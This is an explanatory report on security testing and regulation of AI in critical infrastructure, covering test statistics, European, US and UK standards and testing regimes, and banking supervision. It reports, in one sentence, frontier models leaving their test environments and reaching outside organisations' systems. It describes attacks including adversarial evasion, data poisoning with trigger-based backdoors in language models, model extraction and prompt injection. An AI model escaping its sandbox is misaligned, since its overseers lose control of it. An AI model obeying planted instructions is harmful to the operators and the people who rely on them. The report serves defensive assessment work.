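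The draft covers threats to generative models, including language models, under a single heading in only about a page. Someone assessing a hospital's language-model assistant will probably need other guidance as well, particularly on prompt injection.

### Designing the tests

The draft names five types of test: poisoning resistance, adversarial testing, confidentiality, exploitation of the model or algorithm, and composite or "red-team" testing, in which testers play the attacker and combine methods. It also has a heading for the testers' assumptions about what the attacker knows, because these assumptions can completely change the result.

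An attacker targeting the controller could have at least three levels of knowledge. An outsider can see only whether the lights change. A better-informed outsider has also downloaded the base model and can use it to design patterns, some of which are likely to work on the adapted version. Someone with a stolen copy of the finished model can compute patterns against the real weights. Because the base model is public, a test that assumes only the first level would be too generous to the provider. Testing the third level is also useful because it shows how much of the system's security depends on keeping the weights secret.

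| Test | What the testers know | What they do | What counts as a successful attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | The base model | Drive a van with a new pattern past a test junction | The lights change for the van |
| Evasion with a stolen model | The finished weights | The same, with patterns computed from the weights | The lights change for the van |
| Poisoning | The labelling rules | Add mislabelled clips to a copy of the training data and retrain | The provider's checks miss the clips, and the new model gives marked vans priority |
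| Confidentiality | Only the model's answers | Train a copy on those answers | The copy matches the original more often than the plan allows |
| Model flaws | The operating manual | Dazzle or cover a camera | One approach never gets a green light |
| Red team | Whatever they can find out | Combine any methods, including intrusion | They control the timing of a junction |

The plan also has to define what counts as an attempt. Here it is one pass by a van carrying a pattern the testers have not used before, at a time and in weather drawn at random. Without a definition, a tester could count every video frame as an attempt and report thousands from an afternoon's driving.

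### What a clean result supports

Suppose that the testers make n independent attempts and none succeeds. If each attempt has a true probability p of succeeding, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which that chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 299 attempts the bound is 0.997%, so a clean run supports the statement "below 1%". For 298 attempts the bound is 1.0002%, which is slightly too high. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives nearly the same bound. The 95% describes the method. If the true rate were 1% or higher, a run of 299 attempts would be clean no more than about one time in twenty.

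An attack that succeeds less than 1% of the time can still be a risk, because an attacker can repeat it. At a success rate of 1%, the chance of at least one success in 100 tries is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. The last column below assumes that the true rate equals the upper bound.

| Clean attempts | Upper bound on the success rate | Attacker's chance within 100 tries |
|---|---|---|
| 59 | 5% | 99% |
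| 299 | 1% | 63% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 10% |
| 5,841 | 0.05% | 5% |

To keep an attacker's overall chance of success below 5%, the provider needs about 58 clean attempts for every try the attacker gets. At ten minutes a drive, 299 attempts take about 50 hours and 5,841 take nearly 1,000. Limiting the attacker's tries may take much less work. An attacker who gets only five tries, each with a 1% chance of success, has about a 5% chance overall. But this works only if somebody notices the failed tries, and no alarm goes off when the model correctly classifies a disguised van as a van. The provider would have to log near misses, where the model's confidence was almost high enough to change the lights.

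The bound holds only for the kinds of attack that the testers tried. The formula assumes that the attempts are random draws from a defined population, here new printed patterns on vans at the test junction. The bound therefore does not cover a laser pointed at the camera. An attacker will also look for whatever works best instead of choosing at random.

An average can hide a weakness even within the tested population. If 290 of the 299 attempts took place in daylight and nine at night, the bound for night attacks alone is 28%. Attempts that resemble each other also provide less evidence. If testers try each of 30 patterns ten times and always get the same result for a given pattern, the 300 attempts are equivalent to only 30, and the bound rises to 9.5%.

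### Acceptance criteria

The provider should base the acceptance criteria on the potential harm and set them before testing starts. For the traffic signal controller, it would estimate how many tries an attacker could make before someone intervened and what overall chance of success the city could tolerate, then use both to calculate how many attempts the test needs. An attack success rate that is tolerable for traffic signals may be far too high for a system that can stop a train.

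The criteria also have to state what happens if an attack succeeds. A plan can allow for successful attacks by requiring more attempts. Supporting "below 1%" takes 473 attempts if one succeeds and 628 if two do. The testers have to choose the plan beforehand. If they aim for 299 attempts, see one success and then carry on to 473, they give the system a second chance to pass that the calculation does not include.

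### The evidence file

The draft's documentation headings follow the same order as the assessment. A usable file for the controller would contain roughly the following.

| Part of the file | Contents |
|---|---|
| Circumstances | Junction map, network diagram, staffing at night, and exact versions of the model, cameras and timing program |
| Vulnerabilities | Priority on appearance alone, public base model, unchecked labels |
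| Threats | Each attack with the assumed knowledge of the attacker, and a reason for each one left out |
| Risks | Estimated harm from one false call and from 30 vans at once, and who accepted the remaining risk |
| Measures and tests | The reason for not requiring a radio signal, the dated test plan, and a record of every attempt, including any that the testers discarded |
| Instructions for use | How to read the near-miss log, and how to switch to fixed timings |

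The instructions matter because some of the provider's measures depend on the city's staff. If nobody reads the near-miss log, an attacker may get more than five tries, and the calculation that assumes a limit of five is no longer valid.

Since the draft leaves ordinary IT security to other standards, the assessor needs separate evidence on the locks on the cabinets, the contractor's remote login and the patches on the central server. Some attacks involve both AI and ordinary IT security. In what CEN and CENELEC call a "model deserialization attack", someone hides malicious code in a model file, and the code runs when a computer loads the file. The AI team may assume that the IT department scans model files, while the IT department may regard them as data, so the assessment file should name who checks them.

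### The ETSI standard and the British code

Providers can already use a finished standard, ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), also known as EN 304 223. ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, adopted it on 8 December 2025, and national bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish it and withdraw any conflicting standard. According to *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, an article by the British technology trade association techUK, the standard builds on the UK government's code of practice and on joint guidelines from the British and US cyber agencies. The British code, which dates from January 2025, is voluntary and has much the same 13 principles.

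ETSI's principles run from staff training and secure design to the disposal of old data and models. ETSI groups its provisions by stage of a system's life and by who has to act, whereas prEN 18282 groups its measures by type of attack. Developers must test a system before releasing it, and operators must then test it, with the developer's support, before putting it into service. In the fictional city, the provider and the road operator would each have to run tests, and the road operator could not use the provider's report in place of its own tests.

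Several provisions would help with the controller's weak points:

- Anyone who intends to use a released model must run its evaluations again. The provider could not rely on the published scores of its base model.
- A firm that uses a poorly documented component must justify the choice in writing, assess the risk and add safeguards.
- Developers must publish cryptographic hashes of the model components they share. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file, so the city can check that nobody altered the model on its way to the cabinets.
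- Developers must tell operators about threats that they cannot resolve.

ETSI requires security testing ("shall") but only recommends ("should") that the testers be independent and that developers share their test findings with operators. A city that wants either of these should require it in the contract.

EN 304 223 sets no pass marks and no minimum number of attempts, so the work done to meet its testing provision could range from an afternoon to six months. ETSI's companion document, TS 104 216, covers how to assess conformity with the standard. The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, rather than ETSI, for the AI Act's standards, so a provider that follows EN 304 223 should not expect a presumption of conformity with the Act.

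### NIST's security controls

American federal agencies choose their security controls from SP 800-53, NIST's general catalogue. NIST is now writing "overlays", which are sets of controls from the catalogue with guidance on applying them to a particular kind of AI. In an outline for a January workshop, NIST (2026) showed how the first would work for predictive AI, which covers systems that forecast or classify. NIST starts with the attacks in its own taxonomy, matches each with controls, sets aside the controls that an organisation should already have, and adapts the rest. One of the two worked cases is predictive maintenance, in which a model uses sensor data to forecast breakdowns and order repairs.

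The example controls are closer to an IT department's daily work than either European text is. An organisation considers giving each training pipeline and monitoring program its own identity, with access only to the data it needs. It scans for vulnerabilities when it deploys a system, after significant changes to the model, and at regular intervals. The proposed additions include penetration testing, the provenance of components and fail-safe procedures. For the signal controller, the rule on identities would at least prevent the labelling firm's account from reaching the live model.

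NIST assumes in the outline that a security failure would have a "moderate" impact. The US federal scale reserves "high" for severe or catastrophic harm, which can include deaths, so some traffic systems may need stronger controls than those in the overlay. NIST has said it will revisit the assumption. In the outline, NIST also expects organisations not to deploy a model that misses their quality metrics, but each organisation defines its own metrics.

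NIST planned to publish the first drafts for comment by the third fiscal quarter of 2026, which ended in June, and to finish the series in 2027. The project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, still had the January outline as its latest text when NIST updated it on 20 October 2026. NIST renamed the page because an executive order of 29 September told agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", so readers may need to search for both terms to find the documents. The overlays are optional, and organisations can use as many or as few of the suggestions as they like.

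The National Law Review reported that in December 2025 NIST released a preliminary draft of a broader guide, the Cyber AI Profile, which fits AI risks into the agency's general Cybersecurity Framework.

### Fixed tests and adapting attackers

If a provider tests every version of its model on the same 299 patterns, the model will eventually resist those patterns. That resistance is useful, but a real attacker changes the pattern after each failure. NIST similarly notes that when an attacker slips commands into a model's input, the system's response can help the attacker refine the next attempt, even if the system cannot execute the commands.

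Weak testing is usually evident from the assessment file. The same test set appears in report after report, the testers had no information about the defences, and there is no record of anyone changing an attack after it failed. Zeros in every category are also a reason to look more closely.

Assessors can test resistance to a determined attacker by telling skilled testers how the defences work and giving them a fixed amount of time to break through. The formula for the upper bound on the attack success rate does not apply to this kind of test, because each attempt depends on the previous ones. The report should instead give the testers' skills and access, the time they spent, and how long their first success took. If two specialists with the model's full weights find no working pattern in ten days, the result gives no percentage, but it is more informative about a determined attacker than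 299 tests in which old patterns failed.

### Training data of unknown origin

Many providers build on models whose training data they have never seen. They may hope that a few malicious items would have little effect among billions of harmless ones. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested that idea on language models. The team came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

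The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They followed the common practice of using about 20 tokens, or word fragments, of training text per parameter. They also trained versions of the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set and trained every combination three times. Each poisoned document consisted of the opening of an ordinary text, a trigger phrase, and then several hundred random tokens. The aim was to create a backdoor that would make the model produce gibberish when the trigger appeared but leave its writing normal until then.

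The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models had seen more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The researchers treated a rise of 50 in perplexity, a score of how unpredictable a text is, after the trigger as a sign of success. By the end of training, the rises exceeded 200. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

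The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share when Souly and colleagues fine-tuned existing models. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an openly available model, to answer harmful requests that were followed by a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack.

The 4,000-item sample in China's test would almost certainly miss poisoning on this scale. If documents averaged 1,000 tokens, the largest training set would hold about 260 million of them, and the sample would have a 0.4% chance of containing any of the 250 poisoned documents. For a 95% chance, the inspectors would have to read about 3.1 million documents.

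The study did not test whether the backdoors survive the further training that turns a raw model into a product. In a separate experiment, continued training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor. The researchers tried only simple behaviours, on models much smaller than today's largest. They also tested only language models, so the figure of 250 does not carry over to the city's vision model. The result still undermines the common argument that a training set is safe because it is large.

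An assessor cannot trace training data that a file describes only as "publicly available" or "from a reputable supplier". ETSI requires developers to document where public training data came from and how they obtained it, and recommends recording the address and time of collection for each source. These records do not reveal poisoning by themselves, but if a source is later found to be poisoned, the developer can check whether the training data included it. If the controller's provider cannot get these records for its base model, the provider can choose another model, or keep this one and rely more on limits to what the model can do, such as the cap on priority calls.

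### Criteria chosen after the results

A test loses most of its value if the provider sets the pass mark after seeing the results. Suppose two of the 299 vans get a green light. The upper bound is then about 2.1%, and the system has failed. The provider might decide that the two patterns were "unrealistic", discard them and report no failures in 297 trials. Or it might keep both results and claim that the target had always been 3%.

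Repeating the test until it passes has a similar effect. A system with a true success rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of passing a single run of 299 attempts. If the provider runs the test ten times and submits the best result, its chance of passing rises to about 40%.

Dates are the simplest check. The test plan should predate the first result, ideally with a timestamp that the provider cannot alter. Attempt numbers should run without gaps, and each exclusion should cite a rule from the plan. A threshold just above the measured rate, with no justification based on harm, suggests that someone chose it after seeing the results. An outside assessor can avoid this problem by getting a copy of the plan before testing begins.

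### A model tested apart from its system

Testers can run many more tests in a day by feeding images straight into a model than by driving a van past a camera, but the results then describe only the model. In the fictional city, the vision model withstood all 299 attempts to fool it. The red team bypassed the model by exploiting the camera feed, which had no encryption. They played the controller an old recording of an ambulance, which the model recognised correctly, and the lights changed.

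Testing the model alone can also make a system look worse than it is. A pattern that fools the model as a perfect digital image may fail once rain, distance and a cheap lens have blurred it. If a tester tricks the timing program into giving two crossing streams of traffic a green light at once, the conflict monitor should override the signals before there is a collision. The assessor should test the monitor on the street to confirm this, and find out whether the contractor's remote login can also switch it off.

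Details in the file can suggest that the tested system differs from the one at the junction. The file may list a version of the model but no camera or timing software, or describe the inputs as "images" but not how they reached the model. The tests may also leave out the safeguards that the risk estimate relies on. An assessor can ask for a diagram of the system on the test bench and another of the system at the junction, then ask for a test or a reason for every difference between them.

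## General-purpose models: designation as infrastructure and government testing

Many AI systems in critical infrastructure run on a general-purpose model, a large model that can handle many kinds of tasks and that other firms build into their products. Only a few companies train the most capable ones. If a hospital's document assistant, a bank's customer-service tool and a freight company's planning software all use the same model, a prompt injection that reliably works on that model may work on all three. If the model goes offline, all three stop at once.

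A sector regulator can oversee only part of the supply chain behind a general-purpose model. A health regulator can question a hospital and the firm that sold it an AI assistant, but the company that trained the underlying model may be in another country and is often outside the regulator's authority. To test the model, the regulator would also need access to it and people who know how to attack it. If a bank uses the same model, its supervisor would need both as well. Some countries let financial supervisors examine banks' technology suppliers directly, but that power covers only finance.

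One possible remedy is to add the AI industry itself to the list of critical sectors. Another is to have a central public body test the models, which the United States and the United Kingdom now do with the developers' consent. The EU instead requires developers to test their own largest models and can check the results.

### The proposal to make AI a critical sector

In August 2026 the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation called on the US government to designate AI as critical infrastructure, as Johnson reported in *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (2026). The proposed sector would include the designs and weights of the most advanced ("frontier") models, the systems for evaluating them, data centres, chips, and the platforms that deliver models to customers. Terrence Kelly and Jessica Maksimov, who wrote the proposal, argue that so many services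 now depend on a handful of models that one attack could spread across several sectors. The threats include physical attacks, such as the Iranian drone strikes on Amazon data centres over the past year.

Designation as critical infrastructure would give AI companies federal help, much of it free. Johnson lists incident response, help keeping services running, cybersecurity software and real-time threat intelligence. Designation would not give anyone the power to inspect a model or delay its release, because the US system of infrastructure sectors relies mainly on voluntary cooperation. A hospital would benefit indirectly if the help made its AI supplier harder to attack.

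Kelly and Maksimov want CISA, which already manages eight other sectors, to lead this one. Maksimov argues that AI needs an agency able to coordinate across all departments. Matt Hayden, a former assistant secretary of homeland security, expects that the government will one day treat at least the frontier models as critical infrastructure. But he thinks it could do so through an existing sector, such as information technology. He notes that the space and cloud computing industries have made similar cases for their own sectors. He also predicts that agencies will fight over who leads, since the Commerce and Treasury departments have become more prominent in AI under President Trump.

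Federal agencies use the list to decide where limited resources go, so free services for AI developers, some of which are among the world's best-funded companies, could leave less for a rural water utility. The proposal would be easier to defend if it covered only the models and the computers that run them, because chip factories and data centres have their own security problems, and existing sectors may already cover many of them.

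The administration has so far taken a different approach. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reported that the vice president prefers working with AI companies to regulating them. In October the president announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal work on AI. *Trump unveils ‘Super Intelligence Force’ as US races ahead in AI* (Gulf News, 2026) describes it as a four-member team led by Jay Clayton. With that team in place, CISA looks less likely to get the leading role the proposal gives it.

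### What Executive Order 14409 sets up

The main US instrument is Executive Order 14409, which the president signed on 2 June 2026. In April the AI company Anthropic had announced that its new model, Mythos, was unusually good at hacking. The order, published as the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up a process for testing models with such abilities before they spread. It works as follows:

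1. Federal agencies build a classified set of benchmarks that measure how well a model can carry out cyber operations. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA share this task and consult others, including NIST. The NSA is the intelligence agency that intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's secret networks.
2. The agencies set a threshold on those benchmarks. A model that passes it is a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA makes the determination after consulting the White House and CISA.
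3. A developer with a promising model can ask the government whether the model is covered.
4. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners".
5. The developer and the government choose those partners together. They get the model early so that they can use it to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

In the second step, "such a determination" could mean choosing the threshold, deciding on a particular model, or both, so it is not entirely clear who does what. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research organisation, reads it as both.

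The 30 days of government access end when the developer releases the model to trusted partners, not to the public. A developer that planned to give its partners a model on 1 March could hand it to the government on 30 January. The order sets no minimum interval between the partners' access and general release, though much of the benefit to infrastructure depends on it. A hospital group that received the model a month before general release could use it to find and repair flaws in its own software, but it could do very little in two days. An earlier draft had asked for 90 days of government access, but the White House withdrew it after industry complaints, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

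The order also directed the Treasury to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" within 30 days to deal with the flaws that such models find. Its members would be the NSA, CISA, and any AI companies and infrastructure operators that wanted to join. The clearinghouse is meant to coordinate scanning for software vulnerabilities, confirm the ones it finds, and decide which patches should go out first. If three companies' models all found the same hole in a widely used hospital database, the clearinghouse could verify it once and send the vendor a single report. The Congressional Research Service noted in July that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget. It also warned that a federal store of model details and threat data would attract attackers.

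The order expressly rules out a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models, so a developer can decline to take part and still release its model. The Congressional Research Service lists this as a possible gap, along with a threshold that covers too few models and a review too short to find the risks. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, supports the order but told Roll Call that he would make reporting and monitoring mandatory (*Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI*, 2026). Representative Don Beyer, a Democrat, complained that companies can still release powerful models without meaningful evaluation (JURIST, *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models*).

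For someone assessing a bank or a hospital, the main limitation of the benchmarks is that they measure how dangerous a model would be in an attacker's hands, not how well it resists attack. A model could fall far below the threshold and still follow instructions planted in an invoice. A supplier's dealings with the government under this order are therefore not evidence of the resistance to attack that Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires.

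### Since the August deadline

The agencies had until 1 August to finish the benchmarks and the framework for developers. On 3 August the White House announced that the framework was final, but it did not release the document or disclose the testing metrics or when companies would start using the framework, as Wang reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (2026). By mid-October it had still not published the framework. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asks which models the framework covers, who has been allowed to read it, and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with other governments.

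The government had already shown that it could stop a release by other means. On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, and Anthropic had to withdraw them from public use. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. On 8 July, the news site Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

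The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps amount to licensing without a law behind it. It accepts that no single step creates a licensing regime and that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but argues that a company that has watched the government pull a competitor's product will treat the next "request" as an order. Conner wrote both this article and the list of open questions, so the two are not independent. Still, OpenAI's chief executive publicly described the limited release as "bad news" that came at the government's request. This fits the argument, but the evidence that OpenAI complied out of fear is circumstantial, since the company might have agreed anyway.

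Under either reading, a firm that had built a service on one of the withdrawn models would have lost access to the model for reasons unrelated to the firm's own security. An assessor should therefore ask what happens if the model suddenly becomes unavailable. A second supplier helps only if the operator has tested the system with that supplier's model, because prompts and safeguards tuned for one model may not work on another.

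The administration's public position remains that companies should police themselves. On 29 September the president and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a two-page accord. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers: controls on the models, an internal team that checks the controls, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. The accord creates no legal requirements, though the president called it morally binding. As of early November the administration had not said how it would monitor compliance.

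### The dispute over secrecy

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) offers the most detailed criticism of the order. Its first objection is that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it. If the benchmarks contain a mistake, no outside expert is in a position to catch it. Its second objection is that the government has published no criteria for trusted partners. A regional hospital group, for example, cannot tell whether it qualifies and has no basis for challenging a refusal.

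The Federation proposes a remedy for each problem. Federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, would act as third-party assessors, but cleared agencies would still make the final decision. The US government already approves cloud services in a similar way. NIST would consult the NSA and CISA and publish criteria for partners based on what an organisation does.

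The research centres have secure facilities and technical staff. Because they do not depend on money from AI developers, they are more independent of those companies than most commercial auditors are. But they work under contract to the Department of Defense, which includes the NSA, so they are less independent of the government. They could probably catch a badly designed benchmark, but would be in an awkward position if the NSA distorted a result for political reasons.

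There are good reasons to keep the benchmarks themselves secret. A realistic test of hacking ability may use unpatched flaws, and publishing the test would reveal them to criminals. Test questions that reach the internet also tend to end up in training data. A high score may then show only that the model has seen the answers. A developer that knew the exact threshold could also tune a model to score just below it during the test.

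None of this applies to the rules for choosing partners. An attacker gains little from learning that a partner must, for example, run a hospital network and have staff who can handle confidential findings. The same is true of the framework's procedures, such as how long a review takes and whether a developer can contest the result. The government could publish the criteria and procedures without revealing any test questions. The Federation does not ask the government to declassify the benchmarks, so the two sides may be closer to agreement than they appear.

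### The Commerce Department's testing centre

The civilian body for testing models in the United States is the Commerce Department's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Until recently it was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and many documents still use the old name or abbreviation. Under earlier agreements, Anthropic and OpenAI gave NIST access to major new models before and after release. Those agreements did not include every frontier developer and did not require anyone to publish the results.

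ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from 8 November, describes an organisation in difficulty. In April the centre's new director lost the job within days, and the next one resigned after a few months. The head of its parent institute has been acting director since. The centre has also stopped publishing reports on how particular AI systems perform, and Congress began asking why in August. The centre's budget is $10 million a year.

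Officials at the centre were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to two former officials. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) had relayed a similar account in October from the news site The Information, which said three senior officials would move and report to the president's science adviser and the National Cyber Director. Critics fear that the White House could soften or suppress findings that embarrass the industry. Supporters reply that a small, neglected office might gain influence and money from being closer to the president. Both could be right, but without published reports, outsiders cannot check whether political pressure has changed a result.

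### Voluntary guidance for developers

In October 2026, CISA, the NSA and CAISSI issued joint voluntary guidance for frontier AI companies, after models from several of these companies had left their test environments during the summer and reached outside organisations' systems. Among other things, the guidance encourages companies to let independent external auditors assess their controls (Johnson, *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, 2026).

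Critics say that Anthropic and OpenAI rely too heavily on a few little-known nonprofits and private research groups, such as METR and Redwood Research, to audit them, and ask why the companies do not hire established cybersecurity firms. Those firms have more experience investigating break-ins but may know less about how a model behaves under test. A company could reasonably use both. An operator that receives an audit report should check who wrote it, how much access the auditors had and whether the company could edit the findings.

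Executive Order 14409 also lets developers decide whether to report what they discover with their models. If a company testing an unreleased model found a weakness in the cryptography that protects bank payments, the order would not require it to tell the government, although an early warning would give officials time to prepare.

Even if the company reported the weakness, it would have good reason to keep the details from the public, because attackers could use them. A bank that read the announcement could not tell which of its systems were affected and would have to wait for advice from the government or its suppliers.

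### Testing in Britain and duties in the EU

The British and European arrangements differ from the American one mainly in whether a developer can refuse and how much the public can learn.

| | US: Executive Order 14409 | UK: AI Security Institute | EU: AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which models | Those above a classified threshold of cyber capability | Those that developers agree to share, and openly available ones | Chiefly those trained with more than 10^25 operations |
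| Who tests | Federal agencies | The institute | The developer; the European Commission can run its own evaluation |
| Can the developer refuse? | Yes, under the order | Yes | No |
| What the public learns | That a framework exists | Selected results | The threshold and the duties, but few test results |

The UK AI Security Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, tests models for dangerous abilities, including hacking, and looks for ways around their safeguards. It does not license models or certify them as safe. Its budget is about eight times CAISI's, which would make it roughly $80 million a year.

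Unlike CAISSI at present, the institute publishes some of its findings. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 described how models had gone from completing about a tenth of apprentice-level cyber tasks in early 2024 to about half. Models have improved a great deal since then, so these figures mainly show the speed of change. The institute also reported that it had found ways round the safeguards of every system it tested. That finding matters more to a hospital or a bank, because it means that an operator should not treat the model's refusals as a security barrier.

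The institute has no legal power to require developers to provide a model, and most frontier developers are American. Conner's question about sharing with foreign governments therefore matters outside the United States. If the unpublished framework restricts early access to American agencies and their chosen partners, Britain could lose much of its ability to test models before release, and nobody outside the framework would know the terms.

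The EU relies on legal duties for developers. Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to carry "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model passing this threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer can argue that its model does not carry the risk despite exceeding the threshold, and the Commission can also designate models below it.

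A developer can estimate in advance which side of the line it will fall on. A common rule of thumb is

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For a model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens of text, this gives 9 × 10^24, just under the threshold. With 20 trillion tokens, it gives 1.2 × 10^25, and the presumption applies.

The European threshold is public and easy to check, but it is based on the size of the training run rather than on what the model can do. A smaller model trained specifically to find software flaws could be more dangerous than a large one and still fall below the threshold. The American benchmarks measure the dangerous ability directly, but outsiders cannot examine their threshold.

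Developers of models with systemic risk have four main duties under Article 55. They must evaluate the model, including by attacking it, and document the results. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and give the model and its physical infrastructure an adequate level of cybersecurity. The cybersecurity duty is meant to prevent theft and tampering, since stolen weights would help an attacker against every operator that relies on the model. The Act does not define "adequate". A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 gives more detail, including that signatories should use independent external evaluators, with some exceptions.

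These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Models already on the market when the duties began have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission can now demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and require a developer to restrict or withdraw it. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. After four months of enforcement, it is too early to tell how much the Commission will test models itself and how much it will rely on test results in the developers' own files.

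The Act also requires the developer of a general-purpose model to give documentation to any company that intends to integrate the model into an AI system, so that the company understands what the model can and cannot do. Models released under a free and open-source licence are exempt unless they carry systemic risk. The firm that sells a hospital its document assistant can ask for this documentation, and the hospital can require a copy in its contract, subject to the developer's trade secrets. The hospital and its supplier still have to test on the installed system whether instructions planted in the hospital's archive can mislead the assistant, because the documentation will not show this.

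## Finance: supervising banks' AI and its suppliers

A bank can usually put a new AI system, such as a fraud detector, into service without a certificate or prior approval. The main exception is a model that determines how much capital the bank must hold, which the supervisor often has to approve first. Supervisors examine the bank as a whole, including how it controls its models and whether it could keep payments moving if one failed.

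The EU AI Act will add product rules for a few financial uses, chiefly credit scoring. Clancy (2026) reported in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* that banks welcomed the postponement of those rules. This is probably because they would otherwise have had to assess their credit models by August 2026 without finished standards, on top of existing supervision. The delay did not cover chatbots, which banks have had to disclose to customers since August.

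### Model risk management

From 2011 until April 2026, American supervisors examined banks' models under SR 11-7, a guidance letter from the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The letter defines model risk as the possibility of loss because a model is wrong or staff misuse it.

Under SR 11-7, banks had to keep an inventory of their models, recording each one's purpose and limits. People who had not built a model had to validate it by checking its theory and data and comparing its predictions with actual outcomes. The letter called for "effective challenge", meaning that validators needed enough skill and standing to force changes. After approval, the bank had to keep monitoring the model, because customers and markets change.

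This process finds many errors, but it can miss a weakness that an attacker would exploit. Suppose a bank's detector catches 90% of last year's card fraud but misses every fraudulent payment under €400 to newly opened online shops. Those payments made up only 2% of the fraud, so the gap barely affects the result. If criminals discover the gap and move half their fraud there, the detector will catch only about 46%, with no change to the model. Monitoring would reveal the drop once customers complained, perhaps weeks later. An evasion test could have found the gap before the bank used the model, so a security assessor should ask whether the validators tried to evade the model.

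Since May 2024, Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) has applied similar principles to banks with approved capital models, and the principles also cover AI models.

### What the new American guidance leaves out

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7. The new guidance, OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), keeps validation and monitoring but lets banks adapt them to their size and to the risk their models pose. The agencies expect it to matter most to banks with over $30 billion in assets. They state that failing to follow it "will not result in supervisory criticism", so examiners can insist on much less.

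The guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents, which the agencies call "novel and rapidly evolving". It applies to other AI models, as Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach* points out. It therefore covers the fraud detector but not an assistant that reads invoices and prepares payments.

There is a reasonable case for the exclusion. Validators can compare a fraud score with what later happened, but a written answer often has no single correct version to check it against. Rules written for the assistants of early 2026 might also fit later agents badly. But the excluded systems are the most exposed to prompt injection. American Banker's *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* objects that bankers now have to work out the risks of agents for themselves. The agencies promised a request for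 information on banks' use of AI, but in July CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described it as planned.

Banks remain responsible for running their business safely, whatever technology they use. An assessor should check which definition of "model" a bank used for its inventory, because an inventory based on the new American definition may leave out the bank's language-model assistants.

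### The EU's register of suppliers

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025. It covers banks, insurers, investment firms and crypto-asset companies, according to RegTech Analyst's *Who are critical ICT third-party providers under DORA?*. Its rules govern information and communication technology (ICT) in general, so they apply to a bank's AI assistant whether or not it counts as a "model".

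Each firm must keep a register of its contracts for ICT services and mark those that support critical or important functions. For these, it must also record the subcontractors that the service effectively depends on. The first annual report on incidents under DORA attributed a third of ICT failures to third parties (Walker, 2026, *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows*).

AI suppliers are easy to miss because a bank may contract with only the first company in a chain. It might buy customer-service software from that company, which uses a second company's language model on a third company's cloud. An assessor can ask the software company which model it uses, who hosts the model and whether the software company can change either without telling the bank, then compare the answers with the register.

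### Tests modelled on real attackers

DORA requires all but the very smallest firms to test the systems behind their critical functions at least once a year. The most important firms must also undergo threat-led penetration testing, in which testers imitate the methods of criminals or states likely to attack that firm. National authorities, or the European Central Bank (ECB) for the largest banks, choose these firms. They mainly choose systemically important banks, large payment companies, and the exchanges and clearing houses that other firms depend on, but they can add others whose failure would do enough damage.

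A selected firm must run a test at least every three years, unless its authority sets a different interval. Banks under the ECB's direct supervision must hire outside testers. Other firms may use their own staff if the authority agrees, but at least every third test needs outsiders. The threat intelligence must always come from outside. A test goes roughly as follows:

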